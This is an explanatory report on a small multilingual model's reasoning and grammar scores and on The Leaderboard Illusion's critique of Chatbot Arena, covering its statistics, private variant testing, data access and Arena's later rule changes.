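An alternative that takes less compute is to start an existing model's reasoning with a sentence in the user's language and let it continue. With Qwen3.5-4B, this produced reasoning in the right language 82–95% of the time, depending on the test, but lowered accuracy by about 12 points on both PolyMath and open-ended writing. Even so, Qwen scored 27.6% on PolyMath, far above L2-Thinker. Most of that gap isn't due to the language of reasoning, since the version of Tiny Aya that reasons in English was also well behind Qwen. Mofakhami and colleagues attribute the gap to the lack of reinforcement learning, a further training stage that rewards correct answers.

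### An outside test of Tiny Aya

In October 2026, Chen and Jumelet reported in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* that Tiny Aya "remains heavily skewed towards high resource languages". They tested six families of models on grammar in 101 languages. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ in one word ending, such as "many details remain" and "many details remains". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

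They sorted the languages by how much text each has on the web. The third column below comes from comparing their list with Tiny Aya's supported languages. The last column is the average for the largest model in each of the six families after fine-tuning.

| Web text | Languages tested | Supported by Tiny Aya | Tiny Aya Global | Six-model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 7 | 7 | 93.2% | 94.5% |
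| High | 38 | 29 | 85.1% | 89.9% |
| Middle | 20 | 4 | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| Low or none | 36 | 1 | 61.8% | 62.5% |

All six models do worse on languages with less web text, and Tiny Aya is much smaller than the other five. Chen and Jumelet also compared it with models of up to 9 billion parameters and still found it weak in the lower groups. But much of the drop comes from languages that Tiny Aya wasn't meant to cover. The lowest group includes Gothic, Hittite and ancient Egyptian, and the only language in it that Tiny Aya supports is Wolof, which the 2024 Aya Model had to leave out. Tiny Aya Global scored 87.2% on Wolof and 90.5% on Welsh, compared with 78.0% and 88.3% for a Gemma 3 model eight times its size.

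However, Tiny Aya Global scored only 66.7% on Hindi, a language it supports, while the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored about 90%. Tiny Aya Global scored 95.5% on Urdu, which shares most of its grammar with Hindi but uses a different script, so the low Hindi score may come from how the model handles Hindi's script. Nobody has tested that explanation, and Chen and Jumelet did not test Fire, the South Asian variant.

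Their results and those of the September reasoning paper can both be true, because the two studies measured different things. Chen and Jumelet tested the base model and Tiny Aya Global on one kind of grammar, including in dozens of unsupported languages. Mofakhami and colleagues tested a later model on supported languages only, and measured its accuracy and which language it reasoned in. But the 93% figure comes from software that identifies the language of a text without judging its grammar, so reasoning in bad Hindi would count as a success. Mofakhami's team did not ask speakers of Hindi or any other language to read the reasoning.

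## What did The Leaderboard Illusion find about Chatbot Arena, and does it hold up?

Most win rates in D'souza's papers come from a model acting as judge, but Chatbot Arena, a public website, uses people's votes. A visitor writes a request and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and only afterwards learns which models wrote the answers (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The research group LMSYS launched the site in 2023. Its operators later took the name LMArena, and by April 2026 they were calling it Arena.

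Companies care about the ranking because customers, journalists and investors follow it. In November 2024, Google took first place, OpenAI overtook it six days later, and Google regained the lead the next day with a newer model. The ranking is also valuable to its operator, LMArena, which raised $150 million in January 2026.

### How votes become scores

A ranking by share of battles won would favour models that met weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sports. It gives each AI model i a strength βᵢ and assumes that

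P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

The site looks for the strengths that make the actual votes most probable, and converts them into scores:

score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) β

Two models with equal scores should each win half of their battles. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of them, and one with a 10-point lead only 51.4%. Scores also depend on luck, since different visitors would have voted differently. After n votes in evenly matched battles, the standard deviation of the resulting error is about 347/√n, or roughly 6 points for 3,000 votes. The site therefore publishes a confidence interval with each score.

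The method works only if the votes behind each score are a fair sample, the requests stay similar over time, and chains of shared opponents connect all the models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's practices undermined all three conditions.

### The authors, their stake and their data

The Leaderboard Illusion lists D'souza fourth among its 13 authors but doesn't specify which parts of the work D'souza did. The first two authors, Singh and Nan, presented the paper at Connect 2025, the Cohere Labs conference. Eight of the 13 worked at Cohere or its lab, including Hooker, who led the lab at the time. The other five were at Princeton, Stanford, Waterloo, MIT and the Allen Institute for AI.

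Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard, so the company would benefit from rules that reduced its larger rivals' advantages. The paper discloses this and explains that the study began after the lab noticed that its Aya Expanse model appeared in few battles and raised this with the organisers in November 2024. Its outside authors make it less of a company document, though some are from the Allen Institute, which also has models on the site. The paper's strong language, such as calling some companies' conduct "a new low for the AI research field", deserves less weight than the findings that others can check.

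The team combined about 2 million battles with snapshots of the public leaderboard from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It also had about 197,000 requests that Arena users had sent to Cohere's models. None of this data included private tests, because the operators remove those battles from the data they release. So the team ran a script that collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who they were.

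### Private tests and the best score

The script found 27 private models that identified themselves as Meta's shortly before Meta released Llama 4, as well as ten from Google and seven from Amazon, but none from academic labs. Asking a model for its identity is a rough method. Two of the 27 attributions rest on a single reply, and another company's modified version of Llama might also name Meta. But the operators did not dispute the count in their reply to the paper, and in LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* they reported more than 300 pre-release tests in total.

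Testing many variants and publishing only the best score inflates that score. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, about what you'd expect after 1,200 votes each. The highest score will, on average, be about 15 points too high. The paper's formula, σ√(2 ln N), overestimates this at 21 points because it is accurate only when N, the number of variants, is very large.

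Singh and colleagues also simulated variants that differ in quality, and found that testing 20 of them raised the best score by about 50 points. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected to an earlier claim of more than 100 points, which it said came from an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. The paper's May 2025 revision gives the 50-point figure in its main text, but a summary box still gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants.

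The estimates are so far apart mainly because the operators counted only luck, while the paper's 50 points also include real differences between the variants. For 50 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each, an exact calculation puts the top score about 14 points above the average, close to the operators' 11. If the variants' true scores instead had a standard deviation of 20 points, the top score would be about 47 points above the average. About 43 of those points would be a real advantage with Arena's voters, and the other four would disappear with new votes.

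LMArena sees this as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is a reasonable defence of testing, but it doesn't make the ranking fair. A company that submits only one model can't use thousands of free votes to choose which one to enter, so a rival that tries several slightly worse models can finish above it.

The team tried this on the real site in March 2025. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

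LMArena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference in their scores is ordinary noise, and complained that the paper had left the intervals out. The revised paper includes them. LMArena is right about the noise, but that supports the paper's argument, because a company that can hide the lower score benefits from noise. Two pairs are too few to show how large the benefit usually is.

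### Was private testing open to everyone?

The Leaderboard Illusion calls private testing of many variants an "unstated policy" for preferred companies. LMArena rejected this, pointing out that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It argued that larger labs submit more models because they build more, and said it had tested nine pre-release models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. The Leaderboard Illusion lists six private Cohere models and says Cohere had tested none before the study.

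The rules that LMSYS (2024) published describe anonymous tests of unreleased models, so private testing was no secret. However, the operators promised in their reply to state explicitly in future that companies may test several variants, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* later did so. This suggests that the paper was right about the testing of several variants, which matters most for selection, and that a small lab could have read the old rules without realising that it could enter many variants at once.

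In their first public response, the operators said, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." Willison was disappointed that this didn't address the main problem, which is that a company can see all its private scores before choosing which model to release.

Llama 4 also showed that the ranked model might not be the one people could use. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Chatbot Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was customised for human preference. They then added the public version to the site.

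### Who gets the data, and what it is worth

Each battle gives a company a real user's request, and the votes show which answers people like. Singh and colleagues used the number of battles to estimate that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, though often under restrictive licences, accounted for 29.7%, and 41 models with fully open licences accounted for 8.9%.

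Chatbot Arena's operators disputed the 8.8% figure for open models in The Leaderboard Illusion and gave their own figure of 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the paper divides open models into two groups that add up to 38.6%.

Companies get more data by testing private variants and by having their models appear in more battles. On their busiest days, one model from Google and one from OpenAI each took part in about 34% of the battles that the script collected, compared with 3.4% for the Allen Institute's busiest model and 3.3% for that of the start-up Reka. These figures come from 100 to 175 battles a day, and picking each company's highest day exaggerates them, just as picking the best of several scores does. Still, a tenfold gap is too large to be chance. LMArena acknowledged that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve users' experience.

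To measure how much training on Arena data helps, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, with a different share of Arena data each time. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, where GPT-4o judged its answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B. *Treasure Hunt* used the same kind of test.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
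|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the 112% relative gain in the paper's abstract, equal to 26.4 percentage points. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, so the result isn't direct evidence about Arena scores. The Leaderboard Illusion answers this by citing a 98.6% correlation between rankings on ArenaHard and those on the site. But that correlation compares different models, and doesn't show that training on Arena data would raise both scores equally.

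Singh and colleagues also argue that the gain reflects overfitting, meaning the model learned to please Arena's voters without improving in general. They point out that accuracy did not rise on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. That is weak evidence, because training on chat requests may make a model more useful without helping much with exam questions. Chat requests from another source would have been a better test. The paper is more convincing on why recent data would help, because it shows that 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025.

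### Models that disappear

The site can't show every old model forever, but removing some can distort the scores of those that remain. Singh and colleagues report that the operators "silently deprecated" 205 of the 243 public models by hardly showing them, while officially listing only 47 as retired. The 205 appears to be a mistake. The paper's percentages for each licence type imply that 205 models were inactive in total and that roughly 170 of them were missing from the official list, which is still a large number. About 88% of open models were inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary ones, a smaller difference than the paper's language suggests.

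A model removed from the Arena keeps a score based on the requests made while it was there. The share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian would have gained from this change only if it was still taking part.

The team simulated four models whose strengths differed between two tasks. Removing one model halfway through, as the second task became more common, changed the final order. In a second simulation, too few pairs of models were compared directly, and four of the seven models ended up in the wrong place. These simulations show that removals can distort a ranking. They can't show how much removals changed the real one, which the team couldn't measure without the complete voting records.

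### What the paper recommended and what Arena changed

The table compares the paper's five main recommendations with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* as of late October 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every tested variant's score permanently | Not adopted. Companies get private results and can withdraw unreleased models. |
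| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Not adopted. Companies may test several, as far as the system allows. |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted. Arena may retire a model if, for example, a newer version exists. |
| Choose pairs of models so as to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Partly adopted. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with exceptions. |
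| List all removed models | Adopted. Arena keeps a public list. |

The operators also made their own change to address lucky scores. When a company releases a model it has tested privately, the model's score now stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. In 2025 they had promised this only for companies that tested more than ten models in parallel. A company that launches a model on Arena before its general release must also now confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, which should prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 confusion.

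Arena's April rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still mentioned sampling new or leading models more often. The October rules mention only adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and users' experience. Both versions say the scoring corrects for unequal sampling, which can protect the scores but doesn't give smaller companies more data.

So Arena has reduced the temporary effect of luck on a new model's score, which is the part of the problem it admitted. But it still lets companies test many variations of a model on the site, the practice that the paper argued most strongly for ending. Arena defends this by saying that companies test many variations anyway, and that testing them on the site gives the public a say.

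### Later evidence

*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared at NeurIPS 2025. The abstract of that version keeps the main figures but no longer names Meta, Google or OpenAI.

The most useful later work is *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) by Yang and Chen, two statisticians with no stake in the ranking. They calculated how large a lead must be to count as evidence when a company may have hidden its weaker variants. Variants of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so they give a company fewer chances of a lucky score than unrelated models would. 27 variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent attempts, depending on how similar the variants are. This supports the argument in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that hidden tests make a lead less trustworthy, but that paper's simple formula overstates the effect because it treats the errors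 as independent. Yang and Chen took the number 27 from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, so their work does not confirm the count.

They also checked 394 leads between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by fixed tests instead of votes. In 391 cases the lead was too small to be statistically significant, even assuming that nobody had hidden any variants.
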